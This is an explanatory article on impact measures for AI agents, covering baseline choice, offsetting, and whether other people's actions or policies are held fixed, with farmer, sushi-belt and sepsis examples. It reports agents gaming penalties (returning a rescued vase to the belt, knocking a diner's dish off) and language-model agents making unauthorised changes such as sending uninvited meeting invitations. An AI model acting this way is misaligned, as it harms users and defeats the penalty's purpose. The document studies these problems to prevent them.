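# Holding other agents fixed or letting them re-optimise when measuring an AI's impact

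## What does an impact measure compare, and where do other people come in?

An impact measure quantifies how much an AI system changes the world. Researchers developed these measures for reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, receives a numerical reward after each action and learns to collect as much reward as it can. They usually propose subtracting the agent's impact from its reward as a penalty, so that the agent gets more reward for doing its job carefully than for doing it carelessly.

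An impact measure compares two courses of events. In the acting branch, the AI follows its policy, the rule that gives its action in every situation it may meet. In the idle branch, the AI does nothing. The state or outcome of the idle branch is the baseline, and impact is the distance between the baseline and what happens in the acting branch. Both branches usually include other people with plans of their own. Because the idle branch never happens, the designer has to assume what those people would do in it.

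### Why designers penalise side effects

A reward function normally describes a task and leaves out nearly everything the agent should not disturb. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that has to get from one point to another as quickly as possible, with a vase in the shortest path. The agent walks through the vase because its reward doesn't penalize doing so. The designer could add a term for vases, but would also need terms for everything else the agent should not disturb, and there is no clear point at which that list would be complete.

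In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) argue that the hard part of the reward to specify is how the agent should treat its surroundings, whatever its task. Nobody can write that part out in full, because it would have to cover everything that could go wrong. But people have already mostly arranged their surroundings to suit themselves (an observation taken from Rohin Shah and colleagues), so a penalty on large changes can serve as a rough substitute.

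Unwanted side effects also occur outside toy examples. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of eleven language models, of the GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 generation, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models made changes the user had not authorised in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. In a typical failure, the model moved a meeting as asked but also sent unsolicited invitations to outside partners. The test's checker compares each change with a list of permitted changes, not with an idle branch in which the model does nothing. The test's makers had to write a list for every task, and an impact measure is an attempt to avoid needing one. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers working on language-model agents have mostly considered side effects during evaluation,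 whereas the older reinforcement-learning work penalised them in the agent's reward.

### The penalised reward

Krakovna and colleagues give the agent, at each time step, a total reward of

r − β · d(s, s′)

Here r is the task reward for that step, s is the actual state of the world after the agent's action, and s′ is the baseline state at the same moment. The deviation measure d turns the two states into a single number. The designer picks the weight β, which sets how much task reward the agent should give up to avoid one unit of deviation.

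To illustrate β, suppose the short path through the vase earns a reward of 10, the detour earns 9, and breaking the vase counts as a deviation of 1. If β is 3, the short path scores 10 − 3 = 7 and the detour scores 9, so the agent takes the detour. Another task from the 2018 paper is making an omelette. If the omelette earns 10 and breaking the eggs also counts as a deviation of 1, cooking scores 7 and leaving the eggs alone scores 0, so the agent cooks. At this β, the penalty deters damage that the agent can avoid with little loss of reward, but allows damage that the task requires. The agent would break the vase if β were 0.5, and would not make the omelette if β were 12.

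There are several candidates for d. Unreachability is 1 minus the ease with which the agent could get from the actual state to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability is finer. Writing R(s, x) for the ease, between 0 and 1, of getting from state s to state x, and N for the number of possible states, it is

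d(s, s′) = (1/N) · Σ max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0)

with the sum running over all states x. In words, it is the average loss of access to states, compared with the baseline. A third measure, attainable utility, averages the change in how well the agent could do at a range of other goals.

### Three baselines

The simplest choice for s′ is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. This choice requires no idle branch and works well where the agent is the only source of change.

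With inaction from the start as the baseline, s′ at step t is the state the world would have reached by then if the agent had never acted. Anything that would have happened anyway affects both states being compared and cancels out. The known weakness of this baseline is offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues put a vase on a conveyor belt and reward the agent for taking it off before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an agent that rescues it keeps being penalised for the deviation. The agent can end the penalty by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. Several versions of the penalty led to this behaviour in their experiments. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that undoing a change long afterwards can do severe harm, because people may have made decisions based on that change.

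Inaction at the last step, usually called stepwise inaction, keeps the agent's earlier actions and takes s′ to be the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. Each action is penalised at most once, so the agent has no reason to undo its work. Some effects take time (a vase dropped from a tall building is still whole a moment later), so designers usually add inaction rollouts, which simulate an idle agent forward from both s and s′ and compare the two futures.

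This baseline has trouble with whatever the agent has already set in motion. In the LessWrong post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Victoria Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020), gives the example of a car that accelerates towards a crossing where the light is red and a pedestrian is on the road. Once the car is moving, doing nothing means running the light. The measure penalises the agent for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not the collision then happens, and from then on it treats braking as a deviation. Krakovna also wrote that most people then considered stepwise inaction the best choice. It is still in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it on the grounds that it penalises an action only once and does not penalise inaction.

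### The person at the end of the belt

The reason to compare against an idle branch rather than a snapshot is that other people and processes also change the world. Krakovna and colleagues made this argument with a gridworld, a small simulated board on which an agent moves one square at a time. The board represents a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish one square to the right after each of the agent's actions. If the dish reaches the end of the belt, a hungry person eats it. The agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and it can get there by two equally long routes, one that avoids the belt and one that knocks the dish off it.

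When relative reachability uses the starting state as its baseline, it counts the meal as a loss. Once the person has eaten, the agent can no longer reach any state of the board that contains a dish, although it could reach all of those states at the start. The agent is penalised for this loss even though it did not cause it. To avoid the penalty, the agent knocks the dish off the belt so that the person can't eat it.

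The same thing happened when the researchers trained agents. They scaled the results so that 1 stood for the behaviour they wanted and 0 for taking the dish. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, so adding either penalty made the behaviour worse. The researchers had tried values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the best, but the scores were still 0, presumably because both routes earn the same reward and any positive penalty is enough to decide between them. Unreachability avoided the problem only because the agent cannot restore the starting state whatever it does, so that penalty stays at its maximum and favours neither route. With either inaction baseline, every penalty scored close to 1, because the person eats in the idle branch too.

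In the comments under her post, Vika explains that a baseline describes what happens by default, rather than what ought to happen, and is meant to filter out effects the agent did not cause. Where people live, most of what happens by default is what people do. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines a baseline value as the value of the future if nobody deploys the AI. The paper uses it to judge how badly an AI has performed, not as a penalty. In its toy example, a 48-by-48 grid, that future is worth about 7.8. Roughly 4.1 of this comes from the state people had already reached when the AI became available. The other 3.7, nearly half, comes from the improvements they go on to make, which a snapshot of that state would miss.

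### How do people behave when the AI idles?

The diner is easy to simulate because it always eats any dish that reaches the end of the belt, no matter what the agent does or what anyone expects it to do. The people in Marklund and colleagues' grid are just as simple. At each step, with a probability of 0.8, they move the world one square closer to the state they like best. Real people notice what an AI does and plan around it. Even an idle AI can affect them, just as a parked police car slows traffic. Lindner and colleagues remark in a footnote that a world where the agent was never deployed differs slightly from one where it is present but does nothing, since its mere presence can have an influence.

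Suppose that on a normal winter morning a robot clears snow from a path its owner shares with a neighbour, and the neighbour stays indoors. In the idle branch, the neighbour might still stay indoors, so that the snow lies all day. The neighbour might instead see the snow and fetch a shovel, or might have known a week earlier that the robot would idle and spread salt the night before. A baseline that includes other people needs a rule for choosing among these responses, and the choice can make the robot's measured impact larger or smaller. Papers on impact measures have mostly adopted a rule without discussing the choice.

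Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on one another, has names for these distinctions. Suppose a clear path is worth 3 to each side, and whoever clears it loses 2. The robot's payoff, given first in each cell, is its reward.

| | Neighbour shovels | Neighbour stays in |
|---|---|---|
| Robot clears | 1, 1 | 1, 3 |
| Robot idles | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

An action is a single thing someone does, such as staying in on Tuesday. A policy specifies what to do in every situation, such as "stay in if the path is clear, shovel if it is not". On mornings when the robot has cleared the path, someone with that policy and someone whose policy is "never shovel" both stay in, so an observer could not tell from those mornings who has which policy.

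A best response is the policy that serves an agent best, given what the others do. The neighbour's best response is to stay in if the robot is going to clear the path, getting 3 instead of 1, and to shovel if the robot is going to idle, getting 1 instead of 0.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own while the others keep theirs. The table has two: the robot clears and the neighbour stays in, or the robot idles and the neighbour shovels. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) defines an equilibrium as one where each player's strategy (his word for a policy) "maximizes his payoff if the strategies of the others are held fixed". Game theorists call a change to one player's policy, with the others' held fixed, a unilateral deviation.

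Now suppose the robot goes out at six and the neighbour looks out of the window at seven. "The robot clears" and "the neighbour never shovels" still form a Nash equilibrium, since the robot would drop from 1 to 0 by idling and the neighbour already has 3. But the neighbour's policy is an empty threat, because if the robot did idle, the neighbour would see the snow at seven and shovel it to get 1 instead of 0. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which every planned reaction would still be worth carrying out when the time came. In the only one here, the robot idles and the neighbour shovels whenever snow remains. The idea comes from Reinhard Selten, who shared the 1994 economics prize with Nash and John Harsanyi. Mäler's *Award ceremony speech* described Selten's achievement as excluding equilibria that depend on empty threats.

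In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a policy first, and the followers respond knowing what it is. Suppose the neighbour sells the shovel in October and tells the robot's owner. The neighbour's refusal to shovel is now credible, so the robot's best response is to clear the path, and the neighbour gets 3 instead of the 1 from the subgame-perfect equilibrium. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) analyses commitments of this kind, in which an agent gains an advantage over others by fixing its policy before the game begins. A leader has to work out how the followers will respond before it moves. Mäler illustrated this with two firms selling the same product, where a firm that plans to raise its output must first account for the other raising output in return.

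For an impact measure, idling is a change of policy by one player, like the deviation in Nash's test. That test holds the other players' policies fixed but not their actions, so a neighbour whose policy is to shovel any remaining snow will still go out when the robot idles. It doesn't check whether those policies make sense in the new situation. Subgame perfection requires policies to make sense in every situation that could arise, and a Stackelberg analysis works out the followers' best response to each policy the leader might commit to. The choice of method can greatly change the measured impact, as it does for a neighbour who has sworn never to shovel but still owns a shovel. If the robot idles and the neighbour's policy is held fixed, the snow lies all day, so the robot's impact is a clear path. If the neighbour instead does what is sensible at seven o'clock, the path gets cleared whether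 or not the robot idles, but an hour later and by hand when it does.

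## What exactly can be held fixed: actions, policies or neither?

An AI runs a pump that keeps a farmer's field dry, at no cost to the farmer. Suppose the AI idles for one wet season. If the farmer does nothing, the flood costs the farmer 10. If the farmer sees the water and hires a pump, the cost is 5 (4 for the hire and 1 for crops that rot before the pump arrives). If the farmer knows before the season that the AI will idle and installs a pump, the cost is 3.

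The farmer pays nothing in the acting branch, so the farmer's cost in the idle branch equals the AI's measured impact on the farmer. The rain, the field and the prices are the same in all three cases, so whether the impact is 10, 5 or 3 depends only on how much of the farmer's behaviour the designer allows to change.

### Three ways to fill in the idle branch

To freeze actions, the designer copies what the farmer did in the acting branch into the idle branch. The farmer did nothing about water while the AI was pumping, so the farmer also does nothing in the idle branch, and the impact is 10.

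With fixed policies, the designer copies the farmer's rule instead. Suppose the rule is to hire a pump when water appears. In the acting branch, no water appeared, so the farmer did nothing. In the idle branch, water does appear, so the farmer following the same rule hires a pump, and the impact is 5.

With re-optimised policies, the farmer switches to the rule that costs least given that the AI idles, which is to install a pump before the season. The impact is then 3.

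| Farmer's policy | Cost if the AI pumps | Cost if the AI idles |
|---|---|---|
| Install a pump before the season | 3 | 3 |
| Install nothing, hire a pump if water appears | 0 | 5 |
| Install nothing, leave any water alone | 0 | 10 |

Holding the farmer's actions fixed gives an impact of 10 even if the farmer would have hired a pump had the AI not pumped the water. A farmer who would have hired a pump and one who would have left the water alone act the same way while the AI pumps, and this method uses only those actions.

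The figures of 5 and 3 differ because the farmer has two chances to act, one before the AI pumps or idles and one after. If the AI idles unexpectedly, it is too late to install a pump. Game theorists work out what a sensible farmer does then by backward induction, which starts from the last decision and works towards the first. The last decision is whether to hire a pump with water already in the field. Hiring costs 5 and waiting costs 10, so the farmer hires, as subgame perfection requires.

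If the AI announces that it will idle, its choice comes before both of the farmer's decisions. The AI is then the leader in a Stackelberg game, and the farmer picks the option with the lowest figure in the right-hand column, which is 3. If the only way to get a pump were to hire one after the rain, the farmer could not use the warning, and both methods would give 5.

The farmer's cost falls from 10 to 5 to 3 because each assumption gives the farmer more ways to reduce it. The same order need not hold for effects the farmer doesn't care about, or for people whose interests conflict.

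### Why "policies fixed" can mean 10 or 5

Suppose the AI gets more reward for pumping than for idling whatever the farmer does, so it always pumps. Installing a pump then costs the farmer 3, while hiring one if water appears and leaving any water alone both cost 0. Installing is therefore not a best response, but each of the other two policies forms a Nash equilibrium with the AI's policy. If a designer holds the farmer's equilibrium policy fixed and makes the AI idle, the impact is 5 in one equilibrium and 10 in the other.

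The farmer could also randomise. If the farmer would hire a pump with probability p when the AI idles, the expected cost of idling to the farmer is 5p + 10(1 − p), or 10 − 5p. Every value of p costs the farmer nothing while the AI pumps, so a Nash equilibrium is compatible with any impact between 5 and 10.

The AI always pumps, so water never appears, and the farmer loses nothing by having a bad plan for dealing with it. Game theorists call such a plan off-path behaviour, the part of a policy that covers situations that do not arise in equilibrium. An idle branch usually consists of these situations.

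As with the neighbour who stays indoors, the designer can't tell from watching the farmer which policy the farmer is following, and so could be wrong about it forever. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which players correctly predict what the others do but may be wrong about what they would do in situations that never come up.

In other games the gap is much larger. *Backward Induction and Subgame Perfection*, a set of university lecture notes, describes a market with two firms. Firm 1 chooses its output q₁, then firm 2 sees q₁ and chooses its own output q₂. Each unit costs 100 to make, and the price is 1000 − q₁ − q₂. Firm 2's best response to any q₁ is 450 − q₁/2. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, firm 1 makes 450 units, firm 2 makes 225, and the price is 325.

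The same formulas give the price if firm 1 idles. If firm 2's output stays at 225, the price is 775. If firm 2 follows its best-response rule, it makes 450 units and the price is 550. So firm 1's activity lowers the price by 450 if we hold firm 2's output fixed, and by 225 if we hold its best-response rule fixed.

The notes also give a stranger Nash equilibrium. Firm 2's policy is to make 418 units if firm 1 makes exactly 64, and 1000 units if firm 1 makes any other amount. Firm 1 does best by making 64, and the price is 518. If firm 1 idles and firm 2's policy stays fixed, firm 2 makes 1000 units and the price falls to 0, so firm 1's activity appears to raise the price by 518. But if firm 2 instead maximised its own profit when firm 1 idled, it would make 450 units at a price of 550, so firm 1's activity would lower the price by 32. In this case, firm 2's off-path plan determines both the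 sign and the size of the measured impact.

An obvious remedy is to require the fixed policies to be subgame-perfect. This rules out the firm that floods the market and the farmer who watches the field flood, and it leaves 5 as the only answer for the pump.

The remedy creates a problem when the off-path plan is what deters other agents from acting differently. *Subgame Perfection*, a textbook chapter, describes a coffee van that is considering parking near an established café. If the van stays away, the café gets 5 and the van 1. If the van comes, each gets 2 if the café keeps its prices and 0 if it starts a price war. In one Nash equilibrium, the van stays away because the café's policy is to respond with a price war. Suppose an analyst wants to measure how the van's arrival would affect the café, and replaces the price war with the sensible reaction of keeping prices. The café's loss shrinks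 from 5 to 3. But the van does better by coming if the café will keep its prices, so the situation the analyst started from is no longer an equilibrium. The farmer's case avoids this problem because the AI pumps regardless of what the farmer plans to do about water.

Real people also sometimes carry out plans that hurt them. The lecture notes discuss a chain store that faces a new competitor in each of many cities, with the payoffs from the café example in each. Subgame perfection predicts that the store never fights, but the notes question whether a competitor should still rely on that prediction after seeing the store fight the first ten. A store with many cities ahead of it may want a reputation for toughness, and a farmer with many seasons ahead might likewise leave a field under water to shame the pump's owner. The assumption that the farmer is "sensible" could therefore be wrong, but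 the Nash equilibrium doesn't supply a better one.

### Effects that pass through other agents

Measuring an AI's impact with other agents' policies held fixed includes the effects of their responses to the AI, which freezing their actions leaves out. Researchers in causal inference have tried to measure those effects separately, mainly to decide who is responsible when something goes wrong.

*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) starts with an example in which an AI and a clinician treat a hospital patient for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The AI suggests a treatment, and the clinician accepts or overrides it. Suppose the AI suggests treatment C and the patient does badly, and an analysis finds that the patient would probably have recovered had the AI suggested treatment E. The clinician might have distrusted E and replaced it with something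 else, and that replacement might be why the patient would have recovered. The finding therefore doesn't show that E is the better treatment.

The researchers describe the situation with two kinds of equation:

Sₜ = f(Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, Uₜ)

Aᵢ,ₜ = gᵢ(Sₜ, Uᵢ,ₜ)

The state of the world at step t, Sₜ, depends on the previous state, everyone's previous actions Aₜ₋₁ and a random draw Uₜ. Agent i's policy, gᵢ, determines its action from the state it sees and a random draw of its own. When agents take turns, what an agent sees includes the moves already made in that round. The random draws represent luck. The analyst keeps them the same when comparing two runs, so a patient with a strong constitution in one run also has one in the other.

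The total counterfactual effect of E is the probability that the patient would have recovered under E, given everything that happened in the recorded run, minus the recorded outcome (1 for recovery, 0 otherwise). Everyone responds to E according to their policies, so this is a comparison with fixed policies. The agent-specific effect is the part of the effect that reaches the patient through the clinician alone. Its definition uses three runs:

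| | Recorded run | Alternative run | Spliced run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's first suggestion | C | E | C |
| Clinician's first decision | As recorded | Response to E | As in the alternative run |
| AI's second suggestion | As recorded | Response to the new situation | As recorded |
| Clinician's second decision | As recorded | Response to the new situation | As in the alternative run |
| Patient's condition | As recorded | Follows from the actions above | Follows from the actions above |

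In the spliced run the AI does what it really did, and the clinician behaves as though the AI had suggested E. The clinician-specific effect is the probability of recovery in the spliced run minus the recorded outcome. An analyst can estimate it in five steps:

1. Draw a set of values for the luck terms that fits everything in the recorded run.
2. Change the AI's suggestion to E, let everyone respond with that same luck, and write down what the clinician does from then on.
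3. Go back to C. Reset the AI's later actions to their factual values, and give the clinician the actions from step 2.
4. Let the patient's condition develop from these actions, again with the same luck, and note the outcome.
5. Repeat with new draws, and subtract the recorded outcome from the share of spliced runs that end in recovery.

When there are more agents, the analyst chooses the group whose influence they want to measure. In step 3, members of the group take their counterfactual actions, and everyone else takes their factual ones.

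The same procedure works for the pump. The recorded run is the acting branch, in which the AI pumps. In the alternative run the AI idles, and a farmer who would hire a pump does so. In the spliced run, the AI pumps and the farmer still hires a pump, even though the field is already dry. The hire costs 4 and no crops rot, so the farmer-specific effect of idling is 4. For a farmer who would leave the water alone, the effect is 0. The spliced run isolates one channel and is not a forecast, since nobody would really hire a pump for a dry field.

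An older tool, the path-specific effect, compares only two runs and cuts links in the causal graph to isolate a channel. Triantafyllou and colleagues show how this can fail, using the example of a clinician who ignores the AI's suggestions and takes over whenever the patient is critical. Changing the AI's suggestion can still affect what this clinician does later, because it affects the patient. One natural choice of links to cut blocks this route, so the measured effect is always 0. If the analyst restores the missing link, the measured effect through the clinician can be positive even when the clinician never overrides anything. The spliced run avoids both errors.

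The method still needs an assumption that observation can't check. The researchers prove that when the outcome comes more than one step after the action, data on what agents did and what followed do not determine the agent-specific effect, because different models of chance can fit the same data but imply different answers about what would have happened. They therefore assume noise monotonicity, which means that the possible values of each variable have an order and a higher value of the random noise never produces a lower value of the variable. Observed frequencies can't refute this assumption, because any process of this kind can be described in a way that satisfies it.

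Their first experiment tested how much errors matter. Six simulated agents crossed a small graph and had to finish with two agents at each of three end points. From 500 failed runs, the researchers picked out 854 alternative actions that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 0.75. They knew the true model, so they could check their estimates against the correct values. The estimates remained fairly accurate when the assumed rates at which each agent acts at random were off by up to 0.05. Assuming a wrong order for the values could reduce accuracy considerably more. A designer who holds policies fixed can evidently tolerate small errors about how people behave, but errors about off-path behaviour are unlikely to be small because no data constrain them.

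The second experiment simulated the sepsis case. The AI chose among eight combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and mechanical ventilation, and the patient had to survive 20 rounds or leave hospital earlier. The researchers trained the AI on a model in which antibiotics work better and vasopressors work worse than in the simulator, so that the clinician would have something to correct. A trust parameter between 0 and 1 set how readily the clinician accepted the AI's suggestions. From 100 failed treatments at each level of trust, the researchers selected 9,197 alternative actions with a total effect of at least 0.8.

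Even with trust at 0.6, close to 40% of the selected AI actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. In these cases, an apparently better suggestion from the AI would have worked largely through the clinician's response. The average clinician-specific effect fell as trust rose and reached 0 when the clinician accepted every AI action, while the path-specific effect stayed positive. The sample contains only failures that one different action would probably have prevented, so 40% is not an estimate for treatment in general. The clinician was also simulated, and the researchers knew its policy exactly.

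### Dividing an effect between agents and the environment

If part of an effect passes through other agents, the rest should pass through the environment. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024; revised for publication in 2025) shows that measuring the two parts separately and adding them up doesn't give the total effect, and provides a formula that does.

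The state-specific effect is the effect of an action when all later actions stay at their factual values. This is the same as the frozen-actions comparison, and for the pump it is 10. When the group includes every agent, the total agent-specific effect is 4 for a farmer who would hire a pump. The two effects add up to 14, but the total effect with fixed policies is 5. The sum is too high because it counts both the full flood damage, which occurs only if the farmer does not respond, and the price of responding.

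The formula replaces the state-specific effect with one that runs in the opposite direction. It starts from the alternative run, keeps everyone's later actions as they are there, and undoes the original change:

total effect = total agent-specific effect − reverse state-specific effect

In the pump example's alternative run, the AI is idle and the farmer hires a pump, at a cost of 5. If the AI does not idle but the farmer still hires the pump, the cost is 4, so the reverse state-specific effect is 4 − 5 = −1. The total effect is 4 − (−1) = 5, as it should be. The farmer's response accounts for 4 of the 5, and the water itself accounts for the other 1, through rotten crops.

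The farmer's response reduced the loss from 10 with frozen actions to 5 with fixed policies. The decomposition assigns 4 of the remaining 5 to that response because it traces how the loss arises relative to a season in which the AI pumped. This share doesn't mean that the response caused most of the loss. Measuring how much the response helped requires comparing the frozen and reacting farmer directly.

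Triantafyllou and colleagues examined a treatment in the sepsis simulator that failed after the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation at step 10. Had the clinician given vasopressors instead of ventilation, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success. Of those 82 percentage points, 37.4 came through later decisions by the AI and the clinician, and 44.6 through the patient's condition. More of the 37.4 points came through the AI's decisions than through the clinician's. They suggest that a clinician who could not have foreseen how the AI would respond should bear only 73.5% of the blame.

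To divide the agents' part among individuals, they use the Shapley value, a standard way to share a joint result. With two agents, the clinician's share is

½ · E(clinician) + ½ · [E(both) − E(AI)]

where E is the agent-specific effect for the group in brackets. The formula averages what the clinician contributes alone and what the clinician adds once the AI's responses are already included. The averaging is necessary because the separate effects of the two agents often fail to add up to their joint effect. Across 8,728 alternative actions from 600 failed treatments, the discrepancy reached 95%.

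In a gridworld experiment, two simulated robots fetch and deliver coloured objects, following instructions from a planner built on a Llama 2 language model. A pink object earns a reward of 180 at its destination and a green one 150. Each robot crosses coloured squares that impose random penalties, which are much lower if the robot is carrying an object of the same colour. In the recorded run, both robots delivered pink objects and the total reward was 183.2. The researchers then forced the second robot to disobey the planner and pick up a green object. The planner responded by sending that robot to the green destination. In one sampled run of this alternative, the total reward was 199.0.

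The reward rules imply that the agents' part of this effect is a loss. In the spliced run, the second robot takes the green route but is penalised as if it were carrying the pink object. It loses at least 120 on the four green squares, compared with 100 on the pink route, and earns at most 150 on delivery instead of 180. The whole gain comes from the environment's part, the lower penalties for carrying the right colour. Within the agents' part, the Shapley value assigns the whole loss to the second robot, because the first robot never reacts to the change and the planner reacts but cannot affect the grid by itself.

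A second version changed the planner's instruction instead, so that it told the second robot to pick up the green object. The total effect was the same, but now all of it passed through the agents, and the state-specific effect was zero. The planner only gives instructions, so if the robots' actions stay frozen, a different instruction changes nothing. By the same reasoning, an impact measure that freezes other agents' actions would assign no impact on the outside world to an AI that only gives advice, even if the advice is very bad and people follow it faithfully.

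Researchers studying teams of language-model agents have since used both methods. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of such teams, treats them as part of the theoretical foundation for tracing a failure back to the agent that caused it. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) argues against freezing on practical grounds, because one altered action changes the history on which all later decisions depend, and an analyst who does not regenerate the later play may miss the effect on the whole system. Regenerating it takes computing time. In the gridworld, the language model accounted for more than 90% of the time needed to sample one alternative run. But an analyst can put a language model into any situation and record what it does, which is not possible with a farmer.

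### Reacting without choosing a new policy

In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou and colleagues write that the clinician's policy depends on the AI's. In their equations, however, each agent's policy is a given function that stays the same in the recorded, alternative and spliced runs. The clinician's actions can change because the patient looks different or because the AI suggests something else, but the clinician's trust in the AI stays at the value the researchers set, such as 0.6. A real clinician who learned that the AI now recommended different treatments might start checking every suggestion or stop checking altogether. In the decomposition, the analyst also takes each agent's policy as given.

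For the farmer, both methods can therefore produce an impact of 5 or 10, depending on the policy the analyst puts in, but never 3. Installing a pump requires a different policy, which the farmer has to choose before the season based on what the AI is going to do. In causal game theory, a change that agents know of before they choose their policies is called a pre-policy intervention. The methods of Triantafyllou and colleagues deal only with post-policy interventions, which come too late for anyone to adapt their policy. There is also an intermediate case, where the AI's idling is neither announced nor a complete surprise. A farmer who expects the AI to idle now and then may decide that a pump is worth installing even though the AI's pump is running this year.

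## How are the two choices written as causal questions?

A model that represents a farmer installing a pump because the AI is going to idle has to include how people choose their policies, as well as the actions that follow. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) provides such a model, called a causal game, in which keeping other people's policies fixed and letting them choose new ones correspond to interventions on different parts of the same diagram.

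### A diagram that includes the rules

In a causal diagram, an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. A causal game has chance nodes for things nobody decides, decision nodes for actions and utility nodes for payoffs. The arrows into a decision node show what the agent knows when it acts.

The main example is a job market, based on a 1973 model by the economist Michael Spence. A worker, who is either hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. A firm sees whether the worker has a degree and decides whether to offer a job. The firm cares about the worker's temperament but can't see it, so the diagram has an arrow to the firm's decision from the worker's decision but not from the worker's temperament.

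To represent policies, Hammond and colleagues attach a mechanism node to every node in the diagram. A decision's mechanism node holds the agent's decision rule, which gives the probability of each action for everything the agent might see. A policy is the full set of an agent's decision rules, and here each side has only one rule. The mechanism node of a chance or utility node holds its probabilities or payoffs. The enlarged diagram is called a mechanised graph.

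Decision rules can depend on one another. The firm's best rule depends on the worker's, because the worker's rule determines what the firm can infer about temperament from a degree. The worker's best rule depends on the firm's, because a degree is only worth having if it helps to get a job. So arrows run in both directions between the two rules. The analyst also has to assume how agents choose their rules, usually that each plays a best response to the others. In this game, the pairs of rules that satisfy this assumption are the Nash equilibria.

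The intervention do(X = x) sets the node X to the value x and cuts the arrows leading into X. D is the worker's decision, and Π is the worker's decision rule.

A post-policy intervention such as do(D = attend) is made after the game has been solved, and sends the worker to university whatever the worker's rule prescribes. All the rules stay as they were, so the firm applies its existing rule to a worker who now has a degree. A pre-policy intervention such as do(Π = always attend) replaces the worker's rule before the game is solved. The firm's rule depends on the worker's, so the analyst has to work out the firm's rule again.

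The two choices differ in what people know, not in the order of events. If an AI stopped working in January and people chose their policies in March without noticing, its idling would still be a post-policy intervention.

The mechanised graph also shows when this difference matters. Hammond and colleagues describe a second vacancy, for which the firm cares only about the degree, not temperament. The firm can then see everything that matters to it, so its best reply to a graduate doesn't depend on the worker's rule, and the arrow from the worker's rule to the firm's rule disappears. As long as the firm replies sensibly in every situation, telling it that workers have to attend makes no difference. An announcement matters to people who must act before they can see what the AI does, and to people who draw conclusions from what they see, as the firm does with the first vacancy.

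### Forcing workers to attend university

Suppose half of all workers are hard-working and the rest are lazy. A job adds 5 to a worker's payoff, and going to university subtracts 1 for a hard-working worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working one. The worker's payoff comes first in each cell.

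| | Firm hires | Firm rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-working, university | 4, 3 | −1, −1 |
| Hard-working, no university | 5, 3 | 0, −1 |
| Lazy, university | 3, −2 | −2, 0 |
| Lazy, no university | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

If the firm thinks an applicant is hard-working with probability μ, hiring is worth 3μ − 2(1 − μ) and rejecting is worth −μ. Hiring is therefore better when μ is above 1/3. A firm that knows nothing about an applicant puts μ at 1/2 and hires.

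The game has three kinds of Nash equilibrium. In one, nobody attends university and the firm hires everyone without a degree, so each worker gets 5. The firm never meets a graduate, so it can adopt a rule of hiring graduates with any probability q from 0 to 1.

In another, lazy workers never attend and hard-working ones attend half the time. The firm hires all graduates and 80% of non-graduates. One non-graduate in three is hard-working, which makes the firm indifferent between hiring and rejecting non-graduates. A hard-working worker gets 4 with or without a degree, and the average payoff to workers is also 4.

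In the last equilibrium, everyone attends. The firm hires all graduates and would hire a non-graduate with probability at most 0.6, so a lazy worker can't gain by not attending. Workers' average payoff is 3.5.

Suppose a government forces every worker to attend university. Attending lowers a worker's payoff by 1.5 on average, so workers' average payoff is 5 times the probability that the firm hires a graduate, minus 1.5. If the firm doesn't know about the change, it keeps using its old rule to decide whether to hire graduates. If it knows, it realises that a degree no longer reveals anything about temperament, so it sets μ to 1/2 and hires everyone, and workers get 3.5 on average.

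| Original equilibrium | Workers' payoff before | Forced to attend, firm unaware | Forced to attend, firm told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody attends | 5 | 5q − 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Some attend | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Everyone attends | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

For the hidden change, Hammond and colleagues list two answers, −3/2 and 7/2. The first is the payoff if the firm would reject every graduate (q = 0), and the second is the payoff if it would hire every graduate (q = 1). But their description of the equilibrium also allows any q in between, so the full answer is every value from −3/2 to 7/2. For example, q = 0.5 gives a payoff of 1.

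The firm's rule for graduates, like the farmer's plan for a flood, is off-path behaviour, so an idle baseline can again be a range. Forced attendance leaves the workers who never attended worse off by between 1.5 and 6.5. An announcement removes the uncertainty here because the firm then has to plan for graduates it will actually meet.

Subgame perfection settled the equivalent question for the pump, but it doesn't help here. It tests only the parts of a game that an analyst can solve separately, and the firm's decision isn't one of them because the firm can't tell whether a worker is hard-working or lazy. Rejecting all graduates is sensible for a firm that thinks more than two-thirds of them would be lazy. A stricter test, trembling-hand perfection, requires rules to make sense when everyone occasionally acts by mistake. It doesn't determine q either, since the firm's best rule depends on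 who makes the mistakes. If lazy workers ended up at university by accident more than twice as often as hard-working ones, the firm would do best to reject graduates.

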